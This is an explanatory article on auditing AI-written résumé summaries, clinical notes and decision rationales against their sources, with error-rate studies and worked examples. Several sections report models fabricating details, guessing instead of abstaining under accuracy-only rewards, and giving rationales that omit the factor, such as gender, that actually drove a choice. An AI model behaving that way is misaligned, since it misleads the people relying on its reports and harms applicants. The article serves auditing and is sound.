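# Checking AI-written summaries and rationales against source documents in hiring and other high-stakes decisions

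## What these texts are and what it means for them to be reliable

Employers, hospitals and public authorities now use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to condense documents about people and write reasons for decisions about them. A summary restates a document more briefly, for example by reducing a résumé to five lines or a long interview to a page of notes. A rationale gives reasons for a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Both read fluently whether or not they are right, and people often read them to avoid reading the original.

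The stakes are high in hiring, medicine and asylum partly because decisions are hard to reverse once the employer has filled the post, the surgeon has operated or the state has removed the claimant. They are also high because the person the text describes, who knows the facts first-hand, seldom sees it and so cannot correct it. A rejected applicant, for example, cannot point out wrong dates in a summary they never read.

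There is little reliable data on how many employers use such tools. The most useful recent figures come from SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), a survey by an American association of human resources (HR) professionals. It found that 27% of respondents' organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. These figures are weak evidence because SHRM drew its respondents from its own research panel, did not weight the answers, and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. The survey also counted AI of any kind, so an employer that uses it only to schedule interviews counts the same as one that uses it to write assessments of candidates.

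Other estimates of AI use vary widely. In the SHRM sample, 62% of organisations used AI for some purpose. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives the Bureau's nationally representative estimate of 17% to 20% of US businesses between December 2025 and May 2026. Business size probably explains part of the gap, since the share was about 37% among businesses with at least 250 employees. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeat a claim that roughly 90% of employers filter and rank applicants with AI, which they qualify with "allegedly". They add that business secrecy makes it hard to find out how many organisations use general-purpose models for hiring without adapting them. Employers themselves may not know how much they use AI. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, found in June 2026 that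 larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure. None of these figures shows how many employers use tools that write summaries or rationales.

### Where generated text enters a job application

In an invented case, a nurse applies to run a hospital ward. In its posting, the hospital asks for a current nursing licence and three years' experience supervising staff. The nurse's résumé lists a current licence, a post as charge nurse on a night shift from 2021 to 2023, and a staff post from 2023 to the present.

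The résumé goes first to an applicant tracking system, software that collects applications and moves them through the hiring stages. A language model may copy details from the résumé into a profile with fields for employers, dates, licence and years of supervision. These entries are already generated text, though they look like data. A model may then summarize the résumé in a paragraph for the recruiter.

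The AI then gives a score, often with a rationale. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested a résumé screener with six forms of judgement: a yes or no, a grade on a short scale, a number, an assessment of each qualification in turn, a choice between two candidates, and a ranked list. The form determines how much a reader can check. A reader can't see the steps behind a bare number, but an assessment of each qualification includes separate statements about the licence and supervision, and a recruiter can check each one against the résumé.

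If the nurse gets an interview, software may transcribe the recording and a model may turn the transcript into notes. A model may also draft the rejection email. It is unclear how common these later uses are. SHRM found that typical uses of AI in HR include parsing résumés and scheduling interviews, while note-takers and automatic replies are among the tools HR staff would like to have.

The source document, the text the model works from, changes along this path. For the profile, it is the résumé. For the score, it may be the profile alone. Suppose the extraction step wrongly put "three years" in the supervision box. A rationale that credits the nurse with three years would then match the profile, and a reviewer could find the error only by checking the résumé. Such errors matter even when a recruiter makes the final decision because, as Roy and colleagues point out, the screening system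 can influence, before any human review, which applications get attention and how candidates appear.

### How a model writes a plausible sentence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one of the likely ones. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

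p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

"All the text so far" includes the instructions and the résumé. If the résumé contains "charge nurse, 2021 to 2023", those words become very likely to appear in the summary, which is why much of a typical summary is right. Patterns from training also make words common in nurses' profiles more likely, and the model's calculations don't mark whether a word was copied from the résumé or filled in from those patterns. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes the model as predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts.

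Extracting details from medical studies closely resembles filling in the boxes in an applicant's profile. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review of software for extracting study details, reports that missing information led models to produce plausible but fictional content. Some made up the number of participants. Models tuned on randomised trials and then applied to other kinds of papers supplied details expected in a trial. A résumé that doesn't state years of supervision leaves the same kind of gap.

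### Why training can reward a guess over "not stated"

Developers first fit a model to an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust it to give useful answers and judge progress largely by scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods, called hallucinations, to both stages.

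Their result on pretraining links writing to an easier task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. For a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, they prove that, up to small corrections,

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting.

Spelling follows patterns, so correct spellings are easy to tell from incorrect ones and the lower bound on errors is low. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An applicant's work history is similarly hard to infer, so if it is not in the prompt, the model has little basis for getting it right.

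The argument about post-training is that most benchmarks reward guessing, as many exams do, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Suppose the résumé doesn't include how long the candidate supervised others, and the guess "three years" has a 30% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "not stated" earns 0, so guessing scores better, as it would even with a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, answering scores better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the same guess earns an average of 0.3 − (0.7 × 3) = −1.8. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

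*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later journal version, shows why a developer who looked only at accuracy would discard a safeguard against wrong answers. It reports tests of four leading models on 4,326 factual questions. Under the safeguard, the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61%, while the scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%.

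Training experiments support this. *KARL* (2026) rewarded a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model became more accurate but stopped declining to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also rewarded answers that openly expressed uncertainty. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then declined to answer 55% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

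Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this diagnosis. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, must always output some token. They argue that it stores associations between words but no model of the world, so it cannot detect when it lacks the facts, and "I don't know" is just another learned phrase. They conclude that only an outside module can stop false answers, by checking each claim against a structured store of facts and blocking those that fail. Their module blocked every false answer in their own tests. This works where such a store exists, as it does for nursing licences, but there is unlikely to be one that records who ran a night shift in 2022.

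Their claim that a model has no usable sign of its own ignorance does not fit the evidence well. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the model abstained mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models. Just before the first word of each answer, they compared the scores of the most likely answering token and the most likely abstaining token. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in all 30 combinations of model and question set. Even so, it favoured answering in 27% of unanswerable cases on average, and in 41% for the worst model. One of the question sets pairs questions with passages that lack the answer, which is similar to asking about a fact missing from a résumé. Larger models also have this problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention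 Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models answer solvable questions well but are poor at abstaining when essential information is missing.

So rewards do seem to matter, but Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that outside checks are needed. After its improved training, Qwen3-8B still gave wrong answers to about 60% of the questions it attempted in that set. These percentages come from question-answering tests, many of which test recall. They are not error rates for résumé summaries, where most of the facts are in the prompt.

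The wording of a request can also lead a model to make things up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, with and without a request for citations. The request sharply raised the rate of made-up citations in post-trained models but not in the original base models, and its effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. It remains unclear whether reward during training is the cause, and Naboulsi grants that simply following instructions could produce the same result. Whatever the cause, a similar problem is likely in recruiting. If a form requires a figure for years of supervision, a model may invent one when the résumé doesn't give it.

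### Support, truth and influence

Calling such text reliable can mean that the source document supports its claims, that the source document is itself true, or that the stated reason affected the decision. A claim here is the smallest statement that can be true or false on its own, so "licensed, with two years as charge nurse" contains two.

A summary can be true without being supported by its source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of hard cases from machine-written summaries, illustrates this with a simple example. If a passage states that water has a smell, the summary "water is odorless" is true but unsupported. AI-written text about the nurse's application can go wrong in more ways, as these invented cases show.

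| Generated claim | The facts | Does the résumé support it? | Is it true? | Did it move the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Holds a current licence" | The licence lapsed last month | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Holds a life-support certificate" | The nurse has one, but it is not in the résumé | No | Yes | No |
| "Rejected for having two years of supervision, not three" | The score stays the same with four years in the résumé | Yes | Yes | No |
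| "Rejected for being out of work since 2023" | There was no gap; without the invented one, the score rises | No | No | Yes |

Each question calls for different evidence. A reader can check support using only the source document. Checking truth requires a primary record, which comes from whoever has first-hand knowledge of the fact, such as the regulator's register for a licence or the university's transcript for a degree. A résumé is a source document but not a primary record, because the applicant wrote it. To check influence, someone has to change the fact in question, run the model again and see whether the result changes. Comparing the rationale with the résumé is not enough to show influence. Roy and colleagues say that their own audit tests whether the reasons are consistent with the résumé and the screening rules, and does not establish what happened in the model's computation.

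Many papers use "faithful" for any claim that the source supports. It is clearer to use the word only for a rationale that names the factors that influenced the decision. By that definition, the rationale in the last row of the table is faithful even though it is false.

### Precision and recall

A summary can mislead even if every claim in it is true and supported by the source, because it can leave out a fact that would have got a nurse an interview. Checking the claims one by one won't reveal the omission. Reviewers can detect it by counting both how many of the summary's claims the source supports and how many of the source's important facts the summary includes.

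Suppose the résumé contains ten facts that bear on the job. The summary makes eight claims, of which six each correctly report a different one of those facts and two have no basis. Precision is the share of the summary's claims that are correct, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the relevant facts that the summary correctly reports, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Inventions lower precision and omissions lower recall. A summary containing only "has worked as a charge nurse" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%.

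Precision and recall also apply to an automated checker, a program (often a language model) that judges whether a source supports a claim. The checker should flag the unsupported claims. Suppose 10 claims in 100 are unsupported, and the checker flags 12 claims, 6 of which are unsupported. Its precision is 50% (6 of 12) and its recall is 60% (6 of 10). Someone spends time reviewing six supported claims, and four unsupported ones reach the recruiter. A checker that flagged all 100 claims would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, and someone would still have to review every claim.

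## How summaries go wrong, and how often

Fabrications and distortions lower a summary's precision. A fabrication has no basis in the source document, while a distortion changes the strength, date, person or meaning of something in the source. Omissions lower the summary's recall by leaving out facts that matter to the decision. The invented examples below come from the file of the nurse who has applied to run a hospital ward. The file now also holds a reference and an interview transcript.

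| Error | Source document | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Résumé: "Charge nurse, night shift, 2021 to 2023" | "Led a team of twelve as charge nurse" |
| Distortion: lost hedge | Reference: "Could probably run a ward with some support" | "Able to run a ward" |
| Distortion: inflated seniority | Résumé: "Helped the ward manager plan rotas" | "Managed ward rotas" |
| Distortion: wrong date | Résumé: "Charge nurse, 2021 to 2023; staff nurse, 2023 to present" | "Charge nurse since 2021" |
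| Distortion: reversed meaning | Interview: "I haven't worked in intensive care" | "Has worked in intensive care" |
| Distortion: fact moved from another person | Interview: "My manager brought in the new records system and I trained the night staff" | "Brought in the new records system" |
| Omission | Résumé: "Acting ward manager for four months in 2022" | "Charge nurse, then staff nurse" |

### What produces unsupported claims

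The "team of twelve" is a plausible continuation that fills a gap in the résumé. Readers have little reason to doubt it, because such a precise detail suggests that the writer took it from the résumé.

Fabrication may account for less than half of unsupported content. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to check clinical notes that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written from conversations between patients and family doctors. The reviewing doctors found 191 sentences with unsupported content and classed 82 as fabrications, 56 as negations that contradicted the conversation, 33 as errors of context, and 20 as errors of cause and effect. Like most researchers on summaries, Asgari and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, so a published hallucination rate usually includes distortions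 as well as inventions.

Distortions are harder to spot because the summary's key words also appear in the source. A recruiter who searches the nurse's résumé for "rotas" will find the word, and the summary will seem accurate. A model told to be brief has to cut something, and hedges such as "probably" and "with some support" are easy to lose because the sentence is still grammatical without them. Shortening can also overstate seniority, as when "helped the ward manager plan" becomes "managed". The wrong date in the table combines the start date of one job with the "present" end date of the next.

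*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) describes how small changes of wording can broaden a scientific finding. A summary may drop a quantity, so that a result for 75% of patients becomes a statement about patients in general. It may change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample reads as a general truth. It may also turn a description into a recommendation. Summaries of references and interview notes can make the same changes. "Handled two difficult handovers well last winter" can become "handles difficult handovers well", which is a claim about the nurse's character that the referee never made.

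A summary can also attach a fact to the wrong person, job or document, so that every word appears somewhere in the file and only the link between them is wrong. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of small models that summarised reports on stroke treatment, reports hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Of the errors, 45% gave the wrong side of the body and another 31% the wrong blood vessel. The study explains that such reports repeat these terms constantly and use many similar names, which makes it easier for a model to combine them wrongly. A career history with four nursing posts at two hospitals has much the same repetition and similar names. The risk is probably greater when one prompt contains several applicants' files, since a qualification can then move from one applicant to another.

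### Why an omission leaves no trace

A summary has to leave out most of its source, and the model has to select what to keep, sometimes without the job's requirements in the prompt. Four months as acting ward manager is a minor line in a general career history, but it may be the most important one in an application to run a ward. Asgari and colleagues similarly say that how much a medical note should leave out depends on the context and on who will read it.

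Suppose a second nurse has the same résumé except for the acting post. Both résumés can be summarized as "Charge nurse, then staff nurse", so neither a person nor a program can tell from that summary alone which résumé it came from, or whether anything is missing. A reader can look up a fabricated statement in the source, but will find an omission only by starting from the source.

Readers may also assume that anything a summary leaves out doesn't exist. The AI Health Pulse newsletter article *How probabilistic drafting is reshaping clinical accountability* describes this in medicine, where people treat unrecorded symptoms as absent. A recruiter who sees no management experience in a summary could similarly conclude that the applicant has none.

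### Longer documents and later sentences

Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting unsupported text, runs a public leaderboard of how often models add such text to summaries. Each model summarises the same set of articles, an automated checker passes or fails each summary as a whole, and the model's score is the share of its summaries that fail.

The original version of Vectara's *Leaderboard Comparing LLM Performance at Producing Hallucinations when Summarizing Short Documents* (2023) used short texts. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives their median length as about 217 words, which is shorter than most résumés, and a quarter of them had 42 words or fewer. By April 2025, the best models on the leaderboard had hallucination rates of 0.7% to 1.2%.

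In late 2025 Vectara introduced a harder version with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as pages from a technical manual. Vectara prompted models to use only the passage, infer nothing and keep within 20% of the original length. At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Several more capable models did worse, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, all above 10%. Newer models have since overtaken these, but it still isn't safe to assume that the model with the best reasoning also writes the best-supported summaries.

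The rise from about 1% to 3% or more doesn't show the effect of length alone, because Vectara also changed the subjects, the prompt and the checker. But when Vectara sorted the articles within the new set into ten groups by length, rates generally rose with length, and were consistently higher for complex articles than for simple ones.

The scoring doesn't penalise omissions, so a model that wrote two safe sentences about every article could do well. It also excludes articles that a model declined to summarise. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate and average summary length, which help readers see whether a model scored well by declining many articles or writing short summaries.

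The later parts of a long summary tend to have weaker support in the source. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, with long summaries of up to 30% of the source's length. They split each sentence into claims, used a program to score from 0 to 1 how strongly the best-matching part of the source backed each claim, and averaged the scores over each fifth of the summary. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the averages with 8,000-token documents were 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61 from the first fifth to the last. Three of the four models usually scored lowest at the end, even in summaries of 100 to 200 words, though the drop was larger in long ones. The fourth, Mistral 7B, often scored lowest at the beginning.

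Yang and colleagues found that in human-written news summaries, support from the source dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end, so the pattern does not seem to come from a general tendency among writers to put the main points first and shakier details last. They suspect a shift in attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it generates the next word. As output grew longer, most of the models gave more weight to what they had already written and less to the source, though Mistral showed no such shift. This is a correlation in a handful of small models, and larger ones may behave differently. The explanation does fit another of their results, in which the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75 when Llama 3.1 summarised a document in pieces and then merged the partial summaries.

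A long assessment of a job applicant is likely to end with the concerns and overall judgement that decide the outcome. If the source documents also support later claims less well in these assessments, a recruiter who checks only the opening lines, which are the most reliable, will miss the claims that matter most to the decision.

### Errors in notes of conversations

Medical consultations and asylum interviews resemble job interviews more closely than news articles do. In all three, someone asks questions, the transcript is long and untidy, and a decision follows. The evidence on medical consultations and asylum interviews is also more detailed, because professionals compared the notes with the transcripts.

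Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments on 25 mock consultations from a public dataset, mostly to compare prompts and ways of dividing up the work. This produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, then checked whether the note included each relevant sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Unsupported content appeared in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

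These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Because transcripts include greetings and small talk that no note should contain, the notes left out more than 3.45% of the *relevant* sentences. Counts per note are easier to compare. On average, each note had about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions.

The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that test, 44% of the unsupported sentences and 17% of the omissions were major. An unsupported sentence was therefore more likely to do harm than an omission, as Asgari and colleagues conclude, but omissions were so much more common that the notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major unsupported sentences. A reviewer who checked only what the notes contained would have missed about three-quarters of the major errors.

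The number of unsupported sentences depended heavily on how the developers set up the task. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 unsupported sentences in 25 notes, against 9 when the model worked directly from the transcript with a structured prompt. Those 54 were more than a quarter of all the unsupported sentences in the study. Recruiting software that fills in a profile from a résumé and then summarises the profile has a similar two-step design. One experiment with an old model can't show that such designs always do worse, but it does show that an extra extraction step doesn't guarantee accuracy.

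AI Health Pulse gives much higher figures for emergency-department summaries, from a study led by the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Of those summaries, 42% contained unsupported content, 47% left out a relevant detail and only 33% had no errors. These are percentages of whole summaries, so a summary with one bad sentence counts as having an error.

In both medical studies, errors were most common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out treatment and follow-up. In Asgari and colleagues' study, this was true of the major unsupported sentences. The plan usually comes last, which would fit the pattern that Yang and colleagues found. The plan also covers what should happen next, and a model may be more likely to add a sensible step there that nobody mentioned. These two explanations have not been separated.

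In pilots on real asylum cases, the British government used a language model to summarize interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before caseworkers could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The evaluation doesn't give separate figures for inaccurate and incomplete summaries, or define how serious a fault had to be for a summary to be removed.

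Even after this screening, 23% of the 26 users who answered a survey (about six people) were not fully confident in the information. Only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information. Some users also noted that the summaries had no references to the transcript, which the designers had left out to keep the pilot simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript to check it.

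The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. None of the faults reviewers recorded related to the summaries. This is mildly reassuring, but specialists had already screened those summaries.

The tool went into regular use on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer in Parliament (Norris, 2026). Norris was asked how the department makes sure that caseworkers don't receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries. The minister replied that decision-makers must read all the evidence, and cited quality checks on interviews and decisions, as well as feedback arrangements that the department was still setting out. Specialists reviewed each summary in the pilots, but the answer does not mention such reviews.

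### How often qualifications disappear

Peters and Chin-Yee measured widened claims separately from other errors. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts from leading scientific and medical journals. For each text, they recorded whether its conclusions included an unquantified generalisation, a present-tense result or a recommendation.

Many originals already did, so the useful figure is the increase. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had at least one such broad conclusion. With a plain request for a summary, the numbers were:

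| Text | Texts with a broad conclusion, out of 100 | Increase over the abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 69 |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies mostly made this worse. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Many people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting.

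Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether each summary kept to the scope of the original. They did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusion, and sometimes it may have, so these are not rates of false statements. An employer also needs the summary of a reference to keep to the scope of the original. If a referee wrote "in my experience of one winter", a recruiter should be able to see that limit and decide how much it matters.

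### Comparisons with human writers

People make mistakes in summaries too, so a model's error rate means little without the error rate of the people who would otherwise write them. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a study with one of the best results for AI. In that study, AI summaries of radiology reports and clinical records were comparable with those of medical experts in 45% of cases, better in 36%, and worse in the remaining 19%.

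Physicians' notes scored higher than AI notes in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), a study of the notes that emergency staff write when they pass a patient to colleagues. On a scale of 1 to 5, the physicians' notes averaged 4.90 for correctness and 4.16 for completeness, while the AI notes averaged 4.52 and 4.00. These averages understate the difference in correctness, since physicians' notes received the top mark in 91% of ratings and AI notes in 65%.

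Peters and Chin-Yee also found that experts did better. They compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

Asgari and colleagues report that notes generated with their best prompts had fewer errors and omissions than human-written notes. An earlier study had found an average of 1 error and 4 omissions in each human-written note. Notes from their best structured set-up contained 3 unsupported statements and 54 omissions across 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note, and none of the omissions was major. The comparison is somewhat biased in the model's favour. The human figures come from different reviewers, and Asgari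 and colleagues refined their prompts on the same 25 consultations they used for the results. They were also testing prompts for their own product. A fairer test would compare the best prompt with doctors on new consultations.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which people the models were compared with. Specialists who write for a medical digest have time and an editor, while a recruiter with 200 applications may spend a minute or two on each and keep no notes. A model could do worse than the specialists and still do better than the recruiter, but none of these studies compared models with recruiters.

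### From one claim to a whole summary

A small error rate per claim becomes a much larger one per summary. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are unsupported and that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each claim then has a 0.98 chance of being supported. For a summary with 12 claims, the chance that all of them are supported is 0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times, so

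chance of at least one unsupported claim = 1 − 0.98¹² = 1 − 0.785 = 21.5%.

An employer with 200 applicants could expect about 43 summaries to contain at least one unsupported claim. More generally, if a share p of claims is unsupported, the chance that a summary with n claims contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of claims unsupported | 5 claims | 12 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
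| 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.8% | 14.0% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 46.0% | 78.5% |

Errors often occur in the same summary. If a model misreads the date the nurse became a charge nurse, it may also get the length of that job and the total years of supervision wrong. The same number of errors then affects fewer summaries. With 2% of claims unsupported, the share of 12-claim summaries with at least one error could be as low as 2%, if every claim in a bad summary is wrong, or as high as 24%, if no summary has more than one error. The 21.5% figure, which assumes errors are independent, is near the top of that range, so it is better read as a cautious estimate than as a prediction.

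At the same average error rate, a summary with errors concentrated near the end is about as likely to contain at least one error as a summary with errors spread evenly. If the first nine claims each have a 1% chance of being unsupported and the last three each have a 5% chance, the average is still 2% and the chance of at least one error is 21.7%. But more than 60% of the errors would be in the last three claims.

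The same formula helps reconcile the medical results. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences. If 1.47% of sentences are unsupported and errors are independent, about 35% of such notes contain at least one. Comparing both studies by document therefore removes most of the almost thirtyfold gap between 1.47% and the UCSF study's 42%.

A per-summary rate can also be converted to a per-claim rate. If the summaries on Vectara's newer leaderboard had 12 claims each, a rate of 3.3% per summary would correspond to about 0.3% of claims, and 13.6% to about 1.2%. A vendor could report either the per-summary or the per-claim rate for the same model.

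### Why no published rate fits an employer's files

Error rates in studies of medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. Differences in the unit being counted explain some of that range, and the choice of judge explains more. Yang and colleagues used two methods to score long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. For 8,000-token documents, the score was 87% when GPT-4 compared each sentence with the source. The claim-by-claim program gave an average of about 0.70 for the same model, documents and length. The program measures the strength of a match, so 0.70 does not mean that 30% of claims were unsupported. Even so, the two scores would give readers quite different views of the model.

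Researchers also differ on whether to count additions that are true but unsupported. Human annotators labeled these separately in FaithBench, the collection of hard cases. Tamber and colleagues report that the annotators found unwanted content (contradictions or unsupported information) in 396 of 750 summaries, or 53%. Including the 67 questionable cases and the 84 with only harmless additions raises the rate to 73%. Both rates are high because the researchers picked articles on which automated checkers disagreed, so neither is an estimate for ordinary documents.

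An employer's files also differ from the material in these studies, most of which is connected prose or speech. Résumés consist largely of fragments, with dates in one column and job titles in another. The recruiting tool may use a model that none of the studies tested, and its prompt can matter as much as the model. When Asgari and colleagues changed only the prompt, the number of unsupported sentences in GPT-4's notes on the same 25 consultations rose from 9 to 54.

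Even an omission rate measured on the employer's own files may not carry over from one vacancy to the next. "Charge nurse, then staff nurse" may be an adequate summary of the nurse's career for another staff post, but for a ward manager post it leaves out the four months in which the nurse worked as a ward manager.

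## Why a stated reason needs its own check

A rationale can describe an applicant accurately and still be wrong about why the model rejected them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier work on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. The prompt described two candidates for a nursing job: an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 runs, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

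The explanations cited traits or skills in about 85% of runs and age in 62% to 72%, but none cited gender. One explanation gave problem-solving as the reason for favouring the younger woman, and after the swap another gave probable experience as the reason for favouring the older woman. A reader who compared either explanation with the prompt would have found little to object to.

### Incomplete and unsound rationales

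Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that had no influence. A faithful rationale is neither. The explanations in the nursing example were incomplete because they left out gender. They may also have been unsound, but nobody can tell without changing the traits they cited and running the model again.

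An incomplete rationale can hide the influence of a factor the employer has forbidden, such as gender. An unsound one misleads anyone who acts on it, including an applicant who tries to fix the stated shortcoming before applying again.

To measure both faults, Luo and colleagues compare two numbers for each fact in the prompt:

causal effect = how far the model's answers shift when the fact changes

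explanation-implied effect = the share of explanations that credit the fact

When there are two possible answers, the causal effect is the change in the share of runs that choose one of them. In the nursing example, swapping the genders moved that share by 44 percentage points, so gender had a causal effect of 0.44. Its explanation-implied effect was 0. Across many facts, the correlation between the two effects is close to 1 if explanations mention facts in proportion to their influence.

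### Changing one feature at a time

An employer or auditor who can rerun the screening tool can apply the same test to a job application:

1. Choose a feature of the file, whether or not the rationale cites it.
2. Run the original file many times. Record how often the model shortlists the applicant and how often the rationale cites the feature.
3. Change that feature, keep the rest of the file, the prompt and the settings fixed, and run the new version equally often.
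4. Repeat with an edit that should make no difference, to see how far the result moves when anything at all changes.
5. Compare the shift in decisions with what the rationales cite.

Suppose a model usually rejects a nurse applying to run a hospital ward, with the rationale "two years of supervision, three required". In this invented test, the rationales mention supervision in 90 of the 100 original runs and never mention night work.

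| Version of the résumé | Shortlisted, out of 100 runs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Charge nurse, night shift, 2021 to 2023" | 30 | – |
| Different phone number | 31 | +1 |
| Charge nurse from 2019, so four years of supervision | 32 | +2 |
| "Day shift" in place of "night shift" | 62 | +32 |

The rationale's reasoning about supervision looks unsound, and its account of night work is incomplete. But checking the rationale against the résumé and the job posting would reveal no error.

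With 100 runs per version, chance alone can move the difference by about 13 points in either direction. The 32-point rise is well outside that range. The 2-point rise is consistent with no effect or with an effect of up to about 15 points. Running each version 1,000 times would narrow the margin to about 4 points.

A yes-or-no outcome can also hide an effect. Roy and colleagues report one case in which removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered a model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the engineer every time.

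Holding the rest of the file fixed is harder than it sounds. Moving the nurse's start date to 2019 also lengthens the career by two years, so a large rise would have been ambiguous. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, which used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, each told to act as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert, estimated average salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Their rationales used more adjectives suggesting warmth and fewer suggesting drive for the female versions.

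But the female résumés contained words such as "empathetic" and the male ones words such as "decisive", and the difference in the rationales largely followed these words. To separate the effect of gender from that of the wording, Keita and colleagues used the same descriptive words in both versions of 300 résumés. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

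A single comparison is weak evidence, even when only the name changes. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes in India and other surnames. But one model gave the same weakened résumé a score of 55 under one surname and 78 under another. An auditor who tested only that pair would have reported a large caste effect.

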